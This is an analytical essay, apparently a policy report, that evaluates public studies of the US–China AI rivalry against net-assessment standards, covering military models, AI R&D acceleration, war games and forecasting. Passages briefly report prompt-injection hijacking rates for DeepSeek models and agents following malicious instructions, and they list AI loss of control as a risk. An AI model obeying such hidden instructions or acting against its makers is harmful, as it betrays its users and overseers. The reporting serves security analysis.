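- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- political effects further downstream

The first three mostly help whoever has the AGI. The fourth could hurt the AGI's owner first, and the fifth could help or hurt, since a country that automates many jobs quickly may face unrest at home. Being first to AGI could therefore leave a country worse off.

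Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase looks especially dangerous because the trailing country would have to decide whether to intervene before it was too late. He warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI has arrived. He calls his method informed speculation, and it can identify mechanisms but not show which has the largest effect.

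### Four military competitions

The military mechanism is the easiest to analyse in detail. In RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) ask how war would change if human brainpower were no longer scarce. They divide warfare into four contests.

Heitzenrater and colleagues conclude that AI favours quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* recounts their main historical case, the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under Lanchester's square law, which squares a side's numerical advantage, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to offset this. Heitzenrater and colleagues think nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a capable rival.

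In a modern version, 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. Against 850 drones, the fighters would have won with about 99 left.

Cost matters more than the count. If the better aircraft is $q$ times as lethal and costs $k$ times as much, the side with the cheap aircraft needs $\sqrt{q}$ times as many, and it spends less overall when

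$$\sqrt{q} < k$$

RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 costs 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. With $q = 9$, the drone force costs 64 percent as much as the force it defeats. At equal cost, the better aircraft would need to be 22 times as lethal to break even. Lanchester's model assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every other, which is rarely true in real battles, and a cheap drone may lack the range to reach the fight. But if the argument is roughly right, much of the military value of AI would go to whichever country can build aircraft in large numbers. China could then copy American advances in software and use its manufacturing strength to turn them into a Chinese advantage.

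RAND expects forces to have more success hiding than many analysts predict. Those analysts expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, but an AI system could also direct decoys, produce false radio traffic, and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The better argument for RAND's view is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information that its sensors never collected. RAND also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", a class of problem for which no known method solves every case quickly. This isn't very convincing, because engineers often find good approximate answers to such problems.

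Heitzenrater and colleagues at RAND expect less change in command. They think armed forces will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them, even though AI might seem to favour a single, highly capable headquarters or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Senior leaders and local units each know things the other doesn't, and faster thinking at both levels doesn't remove that difference.

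"Net Assessment and the US–China Competition in AI" suggests that AI could eventually help the defence in cyber warfare. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw, so AI that writes software with far fewer flaws should help them more than attackers. But this applies mainly to new software. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography were in systems already deployed, and attackers with the same tools could benefit for years while defenders replace those systems. An AI system that guards a network also becomes a target.

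RAND's report is a preliminary assessment based on simple models and history, and most of it is untested in combat. Its most important conclusion for comparing the two countries is that the advantage may go to whichever military manages the transition best, which the country with the best AI models could easily fail to do. The Pentagon, for example, would have to accept losing drones in large numbers and keep each one cheap.

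### A short race or a long contest

These accounts treat conversion as slow and uncertain, but others expect a lead to be decisive almost at once. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* questions what it describes as the conventional wisdom that an AI arms race could be over by 2030. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that, without international agreements, the superpowers will probably race for AI that gives one of them an overwhelming advantage. If such systems are feasible, a single country could become permanently dominant.

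The argument for a decisive lead has four steps, all of which have to hold. First, AI speeds up AI research. Second, the leader gets most of the benefit, because it has better models and more chips. Third, the gap therefore grows faster than the follower can close it by copying. Fourth, the leader turns its advantage into military or economic power before the rival can respond.

The evidence for the first step is now strong. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. On a version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October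 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests, since other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

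Doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Suppose training compute contributes $g_c$ to the rate of progress and better software contributes $g_s$. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, software has to improve faster by a factor of

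$$\frac{2(g_c + g_s) - g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

To double the overall pace of AI progress while compute grows at the same rate, software progress must become 3 times as fast if software and compute contributed equally at first, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

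The same square-root relationship supports the second step. Under this model, a Chinese developer with equally productive researchers but a quarter of a US rival's chips for experiments would improve its software half as fast. If it also had only a quarter of the rival's chips for running AI researchers, and those AI researchers did nearly all the work, it would improve its software a quarter as fast. The model is crude, but it shows why a compute lead might matter more as AI takes over research.

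The third step is harder to judge. The best Chinese models may have fallen further behind in capability between April and July 2026, even though CAISI's estimate of their lag shrank from eight months to six. If the frontier was moving at 1.4 times its old pace by July, a six-month lag equalled 8.4 months of progress at the old pace, and at 1.9 times it equalled 11.4. This is only a possibility, because CAISI tested different models on the two dates and METR's higher figure covers only one company.

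The case for a long contest starts from history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of countries. He finds more support for the theory that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than for the theory that it rises by dominating an important new industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and training large numbers of mechanical engineers to use them. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

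RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to policy and argues that the United States is preparing for a short race to AGI when it faces a long competition over the diffusion of AI. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, expects neither country to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap models and in machines that use AI. He thought American sales of the H200 chip made this more likely. That part of his argument has weakened, because China refused the chip and Nvidia later gave up selling it there. The rest has held up fairly well, given China's lead in open-weight models.

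Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country should count AI's harms as well as its gains. A country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents, misuse and disruption has a smaller net gain than one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson therefore treats the ability to recover from accidents as a competitive advantage.

The best current evidence for the long contest is that the economy has changed much less than AI models have. Benjamin Todd, a writer who expected fast progress, acknowledges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Workers used AI for only 5.7 percent of tasks at the end of 2025.

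But Ding's history covers only three industrial revolutions, and the technologies in all of them required people to learn new skills. An AI system that can do a whole job might spread much faster than a machine tool, because people wouldn't have to learn the job's skills first. The two camps also disagree less about the present than they seem to. As Segal writes, the geopolitical effect depends on how the technology develops. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, Ding's cases become poor guides. If progress levels off, the country that uses AI best will probably gain more than the one that invented it.

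### One advantage in four futures

An assessor can do useful work without settling this dispute. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) suggest asking whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The essay notably treats the value of a lead as uncertain, even though Sullivan was the official who announced the 2022 goal of "as large of a lead as possible".

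The first two questions make a simpler grid. To put rough numbers in it, suppose American developers make $r$ years' worth of progress each year, measured at the old pace. Chinese developers make half as much through their own research, and they also copy, which closes the gap $G$ at a rate of $k$ per year. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{r}{2} - kG$$

The gap stops growing when it reaches $r/2k$. China is then $1/2k$ years behind, whatever the value of $r$. The table uses $r = 1$ for slow progress and $r = 4$ for fast progress, and $k = 0.5$ when copying is hard and $k = 2$ when it is easy.

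| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 12 months behind, a gap of 1 year's old-pace progress | 3 months behind, a gap of 3 months' old-pace progress |
| Fast progress | 12 months behind, a gap of 4 years' old-pace progress | 3 months behind, a gap of 1 year's old-pace progress |

These invented numbers illustrate that a lag in months depends mainly on how easy copying is, and that it can stay the same while the gap in capability grows fourfold. The observed lag of three to eight months is closer to the lags for easy copying. The American lead in compute, the clearest advantage either side has, would be worth something different in each cell.

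If progress is fast and copying is hard, compute could be decisive. More chips would mean more automated research, and the lead could grow without limit because the leader would speed up as it pulled further ahead. The simple equation leaves out this effect. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington would then consider something like a new Manhattan Project and enforce chip controls as tightly as it could. China would have its strongest reasons to steal the technology or sabotage the leader, so the lead would be hardest to hold safely in the future where it was worth most.

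If progress is fast and copying is easy, the United States would reach each breakthrough first but lose exclusive use of it within months. Compute would still help, because anyone who steals a model needs chips to run it. A country with seven times as many chips could run seven times as many copies to search for weaknesses in its own software or to design drugs against a new disease. Sullivan and Feldman expect the main task in this world to be resilience, since rogue states and terrorists could copy the technology too. They think chip controls could still give the United States more time, unless China had built a good alternative to American chips.

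If AI progress were slow and copying were hard, the two countries would enter what Sullivan and Feldman call a grinding innovation race. A year's lead in compute-heavy models would earn money and attract talent, as a lead in jet engines does, but it wouldn't make the rival helpless. China would have time to build chip factories, and its electricity supply would begin to matter once it had enough chips to use it.

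The compute lead would be worth least if AI progress were slow and models were easy to copy. Chinese developers would sell nearly the same models for less, and competition would shift to factories, robots and foreign customers. Ding's history and Kahl's essay describe this world. American companies might even regret building their data centres if copied models kept prices too low to cover the cost, though they could still rent the chips to businesses that use AI.

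The size of the gap depends partly on China's choices. If Chinese developers' own research progressed at only a quarter of the American rate, every gap in the table would be 50% larger. Both governments also influence which future they end up in. Export controls and safeguards against distillation make copying harder, and a sudden American breakthrough could persuade China to stop waiting and start racing.

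Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the most likely world as a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. That is sensible, but the results depend heavily on which base case officials choose. METR's findings should make fast progress seem somewhat more likely. The short lag between publicly released models suggests that copying is fairly easy, although developers' unreleased models could make the true lag longer. On this evidence, a world where progress is fast and copying is easy deserves more attention than it gets from people who argue about winning a race or spreading a technology.

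### What war games have found

A war game lets other people make the choices that an assessor writing scenarios has to guess. There are few public games about advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped to run over four years. Players take the roles of governments and technology companies, choose which AI capabilities to develop, and respond to one another and to crises.

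Races between the teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could steal what it had failed to develop. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. These results fit the prisoner's dilemma, and the theft fits the half of the grid where copying is easy.

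However, these games are weak evidence about real governments. The report rests on the facilitators' experience, not on a controlled comparison, and the designers decided in advance which technologies were possible and how dangerous they were. If the rules allow transformative AI within a few turns, the game can't test whether it will arrive.

An earlier RAND game, described by Wong and colleagues in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), looked at military AI short of AGI in an East Asian crisis. The players' forces included many autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave these systems, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Players also seemed to find crewed forces better for deterrence, since putting people at risk shows commitment. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that faster weapons can reduce a country's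 control over a crisis, even though a count of capabilities would record them as an advantage.

Neither game measures how much a lead of a given size is worth. That would require running the same crisis several times, with American models three, six and twelve months ahead, and checking whether the results changed. CNAS proposes a related exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An exercise on when and how China might intervene to stop the United States would be just as useful, because China is more likely to be behind. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a set of papers by experts who disagree over whether the greatest danger is the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself. Games could explore that disagreement too.

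### How far ahead an assessor can look

ONA's working group in the mid-1980s looked twenty years ahead, which made sense for forces whose ships and aircraft lasted for decades. Twenty years covers far more change in AI. If progress continued at twice its old pace, twenty years' worth would take ten years. If it started at that doubled pace and the pace kept doubling every year, it would take about three. Limits on factories, power or new ideas may well prevent the second case, but present evidence can't rule it out.

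Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened and found that the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have made good predictions.

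Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Specialists in AI acceleration were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

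A typical forecast of AI progress can be quite good a year ahead, though the errors seem to grow with the horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters expected 62 percent and models reached 82. Todd blames part of his own error on averaging a fast recent trend with a slower old one, when the fast trend continued.

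Forecasters also predicted AI's economic effects much better than the models' progress. Most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. This may be the most useful part of the record for a net assessment, because it suggests that turning AI into national power is slower, and so far easier to forecast, than progress in AI itself. That could change if models start to do whole jobs without their users having to reorganise much.

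*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An assessor therefore can't simply extend one series of scores for twenty years, the way ONA could with Soviet tonnage.

AI may help with some of this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But net assessors mostly ask conditional questions, such as how much Chinese chip output would change if Washington loosened its controls, and it is still unknown whether AI can do as well on those.

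An assessor can still look ten or twenty years ahead at the factors that change slowly. A new chip factory or power line takes years to build, a scientist takes longer to train, and Taiwan's location is fixed. The habits of the Pentagon and of Chinese ministries probably change more slowly than any of the technology they manage. These factors largely determine what a country can do with a given AI model. Forecasts of the AI frontier should cover only a year or two and be revised often, with the four futures replacing a single forecast after that. This approach reverses the usual order of a technology study, which starts with the models and treats institutions as background.

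## Whether the public studies meet the standard

None of the nine public studies and groups of studies sampled passes all seven tests for a net assessment, and only JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) fails none. The sample has four long studies, two from 2021 and two from 2026, plus the indicator scorecards, official threat assessments, and the CSET, CNAS and RAND studies of how AI could change power. Nearly all of it is American, so it can't show how well Chinese analysts study the same rivalry.

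### Two reports from 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, was meant from the start to recommend policy. According to NSCAI, commissioners and staff held hundreds of discussions with technologists, ethicists, officers, diplomats, academics and entrepreneurs, and built a consensus from them.

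The commission described AI as a stack of six layers: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, and the integration of these applications with one another. According to Breaking Defense's *China leads US in 3 of 6 AI areas* (2021), vice chair Robert Work said the commissioners compared the two countries in each layer and put the United States ahead in three and China in three. The layers depend on one another, and a lead in one may be worth much more than a lead in another, so the even split doesn't mean the two countries were level overall.

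*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, noted that most indexes still had the United States ahead. The commissioners thought the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. They were hardest on their own government, where responsibility for technology policy was split among several White House offices, which left "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps" and influence the president.

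The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave extensive advice, with recommendations in 13 of its report's 16 one-paragraph chapter summaries. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* recounts that the commissioners asked for \$40 billion for AI research and called it a "modest down payment". Some of the advice was soon out of date. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead in chips, but 18 months later Jake Sullivan announced that a lead of that size was no longer enough.

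The other 2021 study, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), from Harvard's Belfer Center, compared the two countries' progress over 20 years in AI and five other technologies. The work began as memos for the administration that would take office after the November 2020 election, according to *The Geopolitical Olympics* in The National Interest.

For AI, Allison and colleagues looked at product markets, financial markets, research papers, patents and international contests. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 44 million in the United States. China had six times as many patent publications as the United States in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its students had won 88 gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, compared with 55 for American students. The paper's main conclusion, in Schmidt's words, was that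 China had become a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

Much of this evidence was weak. The number of people who pay by phone is a poor measure of AI. The figure for iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, came from the company's own press release. Allison and colleagues also wrote that Chinese start-ups received half of all AI venture capital in 2018, but their source is an article from February 2018 about the previous year. The biggest omission was compute, which none of their five kinds of AI indicator measured. They considered data the main asset and called China the Saudi Arabia of data. But they meant data that came largely from Chinese consumers, not the open-web text used to train later language models.

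Their conditional forecast has held up better. They expected China to have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about putting AI to use, and the United States to have it if the decade was mainly about breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware. By late 2026 the United States led in chips and frontier models and China led in downloads of open-weight models, roughly as one would expect if both conditions held in part.

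The two reports also aren't fully independent, so their agreement provides less confirmation than readers might have thought. Schmidt chaired the commission, reviewed the Harvard paper by Allison and colleagues before publication, and supplied its main verdict on AI. The paper also quotes the commission's warning that China could overtake the United States.

### A bank's seven dimensions

JPMorganChase published its study in May 2026 to help companies anticipate political and technological shocks. The bank had tested Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but its analysts used only open sources. They covered seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomic effects, and military and security. For each one they judged who was ahead and which way the balance was moving, and listed developments to watch, but they didn't calculate a total.

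They also described how the dimensions affect one another. Export controls, for example, limit which chips a country can buy, and its electricity supply limits how many it can run. This improves on adding up separate scores, but most of the links are between parts of one country's AI effort, and few show how one country's decisions affect the other's.

The United States had 53.7 gigawatts of installed data centre capacity and China had 31.9, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. The analysts also cite an estimate from a March 2025 article that up to 80 percent of China's data centres may be idle. If 80 percent of China's capacity were idle and all American capacity were in use, the ratio of capacity in use would be more than 8 to 1. The analysts don't reconcile the estimate with the installed capacity figures.

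On energy, they report that China has added more than 2,500 terawatt-hours of yearly generation since 2019, compared with 221 in the United States. Average electricity prices in China are less than half those in the United States. But prices in Dallas, at 6 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, are slightly lower than the 7 to 9 cents in China's three largest data-centre regions. An American company that can choose its site may therefore pay no more for electricity than its Chinese competitors.

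The bank's main conclusion is that the American lead is real but narrower and more fragile than most people think, and that China is gaining in the areas that are hardest to reverse. The claim about China's gains isn't well supported. Energy is China's clearest advantage, but in the scenario the analysts consider most likely, energy is only a limited constraint because firms can build where power is cheap. The analysts also call the American leads in frontier models, chip design and finance "clear and sustainable", which is hard to reconcile with calling the American lead fragile.

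Some of the public studies argue that benchmarks overstate the gap between the two countries' models, because a cheaper model is good enough for many jobs. CAISI found a wider gap on hard, unpublished tests than on familiar ones. Both could be right if most ordinary work is easy, but the sources for this report include no measurements of ordinary work.

### Danger without a ranking

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS study from June, argues that officials should ask what Chinese models can do to the United States and worry less about how far those models trail American ones. Remler thinks rankings cause complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. In his view, a Chinese model that could run a hacking campaign on its own would be dangerous even if an American model were better.

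He sorts the risks into three domains: military and physical harm, influence over what people believe, and economic dependence. In each, he separates what the Chinese state might do with AI from the effects of Chinese models spreading around the world. His evidence comes from public benchmarks, developers' documents, security reports, interviews and an expert discussion. He covers seven leading developers, though the summary lists Baidu where the main text lists ByteDance.

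Remler concludes that Chinese models could already help with individual stages of a cyberattack and might soon help with more. He found little sign that developers tested for biological risks. Tencent's models refused to answer 98 percent of one set of questions about harmful biology, but a later release refused only 6 percent, and the rate recovered only after outsiders published the results. He also reports that attempts to hijack DeepSeek's R1 with hidden instructions succeeded almost 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for an early version of OpenAI's o1.

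Some of Remler's claims go beyond his figures. He writes that alignment with Communist Party ideology deepens "with every new model". In CAISI's tests, the share of party talking points in DeepSeek's Chinese answers rose from 9.3 to 25.7 percent between two versions. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and an Alibaba model, covered in a later CAISI report, scored about 25 and 14 percent. Remler also says leading Chinese models score about 50 percent on a software engineering test, then cites the same scores as evidence that they can handle about three quarters of the tasks.

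Part of his argument is persuasive. Better American models do not help people under AI surveillance in China, and they may not stop a terrorist from using a Chinese model to make a weapon. Officials also learn more from a threshold for a dangerous ability than from a general ranking.

In cyber conflict, though, the danger from one side's models does depend on how well the other side uses its own. Suppose a Chinese model can find 60 flaws in an American power company's software. If the company has already used a better model to repair 50 of them, attackers have 10 left to exploit, but if it has repaired only 20, attackers using the same Chinese model have 40. Remler writes that more capable Chinese hacking tools raise the risk "regardless of how much U.S. systems improve", but that is true only if defenders can't use the improvement in time.

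He also treats the poor security of Chinese models almost entirely as a problem for the United States. He cites CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. But he also reports that more than 20 large Chinese state-owned companies began to adopt R1 within weeks of its release, and that parts of the Chinese armed forces are using DeepSeek's models. If those systems are so easy to hijack, China has a serious weakness too, and a net assessor would count the problem on both sides.

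### The verdicts

A study passes a test if it meets all of the test's requirements, and partially passes if it meets only some. Verdicts on studies that cover several technologies depend mainly on how those studies treat AI. All the verdicts are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Test | NSCAI | Allison and colleagues | JPMorganChase | Remler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
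| 1. Both sides | Pass. The commissioners compared both countries on six layers and told their own government it was unprepared. | Partial. Both countries face the same indicators, but America's lead in prize-winning papers appears only in a footnote. | Pass. The analysts use the same dimensions for both, and admit that the gains meant to justify American investment haven't shown up in the wider economy. | Partial. Remler criticises slow American testing, but uses American models mainly as a baseline. |
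| 2. Interaction | Fail. The chapter on China considers what cutting ties would cost Americans, but not how China would reply. | Partial. The 5G chapter follows sanctions on Huawei to the sale of its Honor phone brand, but the AI chapter has nothing similar. | Partial. The analysts link China's hold on minerals to American reluctance to retaliate, but don't estimate the effect on AI. | Partial. Remler links chip controls to efficient Chinese models that spread abroad, but doesn't weigh this against the controls' benefits. |
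| 3. Asymmetries | Partial. The commissioners contrast Chinese planning with American decentralisation, but not the conditions that favour each. | Pass. China gains if the decade is about using AI, and the United States if it is about breakthroughs. | Pass. The analysts explain how an American bet on the frontier or a Chinese bet on adoption could pay off. | Pass. Hackers who run open Chinese models themselves avoid the monitoring that exposes users of American ones. |
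| 4. Long trends | Partial. American federal research spending fell from over 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018, but there is no matching Chinese series. | Partial. The stated period is 20 years, but most of the AI figures cover a single year. | Pass. Electricity figures for both countries run from 1985 to 2025, with reasons for the slow American growth. | Partial. Two years of hacking scores combine results from different test methods. |
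| 5. Organisations | Partial. The commissioners explain the gaps between White House offices, but describe China mainly through its plans. | Fail. The AI chapter doesn't explain any major choice by the budgets, habits or rivalries behind it. | Partial. Industry lobbying helps explain American policy, but Beijing mostly acts as one. | Fail. The Communist Party appears as a single planner. |
| 6. Scenarios | Fail. The commissioners want to win, but the chapter on China has no specific situation in which to judge who has won. | Partial. Two possible decades have different leaders, but each country's aims are missing. | Partial. Three scenarios describe conditions for business, but not which country gets what it wants. | Fail. Remler proposes thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no situations with aims on both sides. |
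| 7. Diagnosis first | Partial. The six-layer comparison would stand without the advice, but advice shapes most chapters. | Pass. The AI chapter ends with a judgement and no policy. | Pass. The analysts list things to watch and leave policy to others. | Partial. Anyone could use the test results, but Remler endorses weakening Chinese AI before he presents them. |

The scorecards in the next table are the Stanford, Belfer, ASPI and Chinese indexes. The table excludes RAND's 2015 military scorecard because it models battles. The threat assessments include the intelligence agencies' annual survey and the Pentagon's reports on China's armed forces. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) covers the latest Pentagon report. The Cipher Brief covers the March 2026 intelligence survey, which calls China the most capable competitor in AI.

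| Test | Indicator scorecards | CSET on national power | CNAS on AGI | RAND on warfare | Threat assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides | Pass. Every country faces the same indicators, and even a Chinese state institute puts the United States ahead. | Partial. Daniels and Chang admit that American institutions are slow, but assume this will pass. | Partial. Stokes considers harm to whoever gets AGI first, but CNAS proposes an exercise only on American intervention. | Partial. The models apply to either force, but don't compare the two militaries' current weaknesses. | Fail. The agencies study only the rival. |
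| 2. Interaction | Fail. One country's figures affect another's only through rescaling. | Fail. The argument concerns how inventions change power, and leaves out the rivals' replies to each other. | Partial. Stokes asks whether the trailing country would intervene, but leaves the result open. | Pass. One side improves its sensors, the other uses AI to direct decoys, and forces can still hide. | Fail. The agencies don't follow an American move through China's reply. |
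| 3. Asymmetries | Fail. The scores measure amounts. | Partial. Slow American institutions face conformity in China, with little evidence on which problem will last. | Partial. The five mechanisms can help or hurt, but mostly apply to either country. | Pass. Heitzenrater and colleagues explain when many cheap aircraft beat a few excellent ones. | Fail. A study of one side can't establish how the two differ. |
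| 4. Long trends | Partial. ASPI has two decades of research data, but without causes, and Stanford's indicators have changed. | Partial. Past inventions provide causes, but not matching figures for the two countries. | Fail. Stokes describes future phases and has no long series. | Fail. The evidence is single cases, such as the Me 262. | Partial. Yearly editions build a record of China, but not of the United States. |
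| 5. Organisations | Fail. The makers mostly leave out organisation because it is hard to count. | Partial. The US Air Force's resistance to missiles illustrates the problem, but doesn't explain current choices. | Fail. Each phase treats a country as one actor. | Partial. Heitzenrater and colleagues explain how armed forces divide decisions, but not how these two differ. | Fail. The 2026 survey describes one coordinated Chinese strategy. |
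| 6. Scenarios | Fail. A total has no particular conflict or purpose behind it. | Partial. Propaganda against Taiwan is a specific case, but with no estimate of whether it would work. | Partial. The four phases are distinct, but the winner in each is unclear. | Partial. The four contests have different answers, but no political aims. | Fail. Without the American position, nobody can judge whether China would achieve its aims. |
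| 7. Diagnosis first | Pass. Readers can use the original figures for any policy. | Pass. The framework doesn't depend on a policy. | Pass. The mechanisms would matter whatever Washington decided. | Pass. The findings about war don't depend on buying a particular weapon. | Pass. The agencies describe the threat and leave the response to others. |

### Where the studies fall short

The widest gaps are in organisations and scenarios, where no study in the sample fully passes the test. Only RAND's study passes the interaction test, and it concerns forces on a battlefield. None of the studies traces how chip controls affect China's building of new factories, and how those factories then affect the balance ten years later. Only one study passes the test for long trends, too, but fewer fail it outright.

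The studies' analysis of organisations falls short mostly on China. The commissioners could explain which White House office lacked which power, and JPMorganChase's analysts could explain how industry lobbying changed American policy. They describe China's plans and targets, but few Chinese officials or companies working against one another. An analyst relying on these accounts would have had trouble predicting that Beijing would refuse Nvidia chips that Chinese developers wanted.

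American weaknesses get plenty of attention. The problem in the 2021 reports was nearly the opposite of neglect, because they examined American failings closely and treated Chinese successes with less scepticism. Their purpose probably explains this. In *The Great Rivalry*, Allison (2021) hoped the findings would lead the United States to "mobilize a response proportionate to the challenge". Someone who wants a government to act has a reason to stress its weaknesses and its rival's strengths, as the US Navy did when it claimed the Soviets could outbuild it.

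Seven of the nine entries pass the last test, which is that recommendations don't distort the diagnosis. The two exceptions, NSCAI and Remler, both set out to advise the government, and both would also fail Marshall's stricter rule.

The split between subjects may also explain the lack of scenarios. The Harvard group covered technology in one paper and the armed forces in another, *The Great Military Rivalry* (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2021). The division is sensible, but it makes it easy for both papers to leave out how a lead in AI would affect a war.

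### Has the US government done a net assessment?

Walter Hudson, who taught at the National Defense University, complained more broadly in *Net Assessing American and Chinese Innovation* (28 May 2021) that the US government had never done a net assessment of the American and Chinese innovation systems, either as a whole or for any one industry. He used "innovation system" to mean the network of companies, universities and government bodies that turns ideas into products people use.

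He proposed that analysts start with what each system does, such as its research spending, patents and new companies, over at least a decade. They should turn to plans and laws only afterwards, so they don't mistake intentions for results. They should then write down what they can't know, identify the asymmetries, and stop before recommending anything. As an example, he noted that information technology hardware made up more than 90 percent of China's high-tech exports by some estimates, which might point to a narrow base.

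This order would have helped the commissioners, who described China mainly through its plans. But Hudson's outline has no step for how each country responds to the other, so an assessment that followed it exactly could fail the interaction test. He also makes the Cold War precedent sound better than it was. He credits ONA with showing that the Soviet military burden was 15 to 50 percent of GDP, but Marshall's range in 1975 went no higher than 20 percent.

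Hudson was right about the public record in 2021, to judge by a draft executive order published almost three months earlier in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021). The order would have required a yearly assessment of how American technology sectors compared with those of strategic competitors. The commissioners are unlikely to have proposed this if they had known of an existing assessment. The order would have made the assessment one of nine parts of a national strategy, alongside recommendations on subsidies and export controls, an arrangement Marshall would have objected to.

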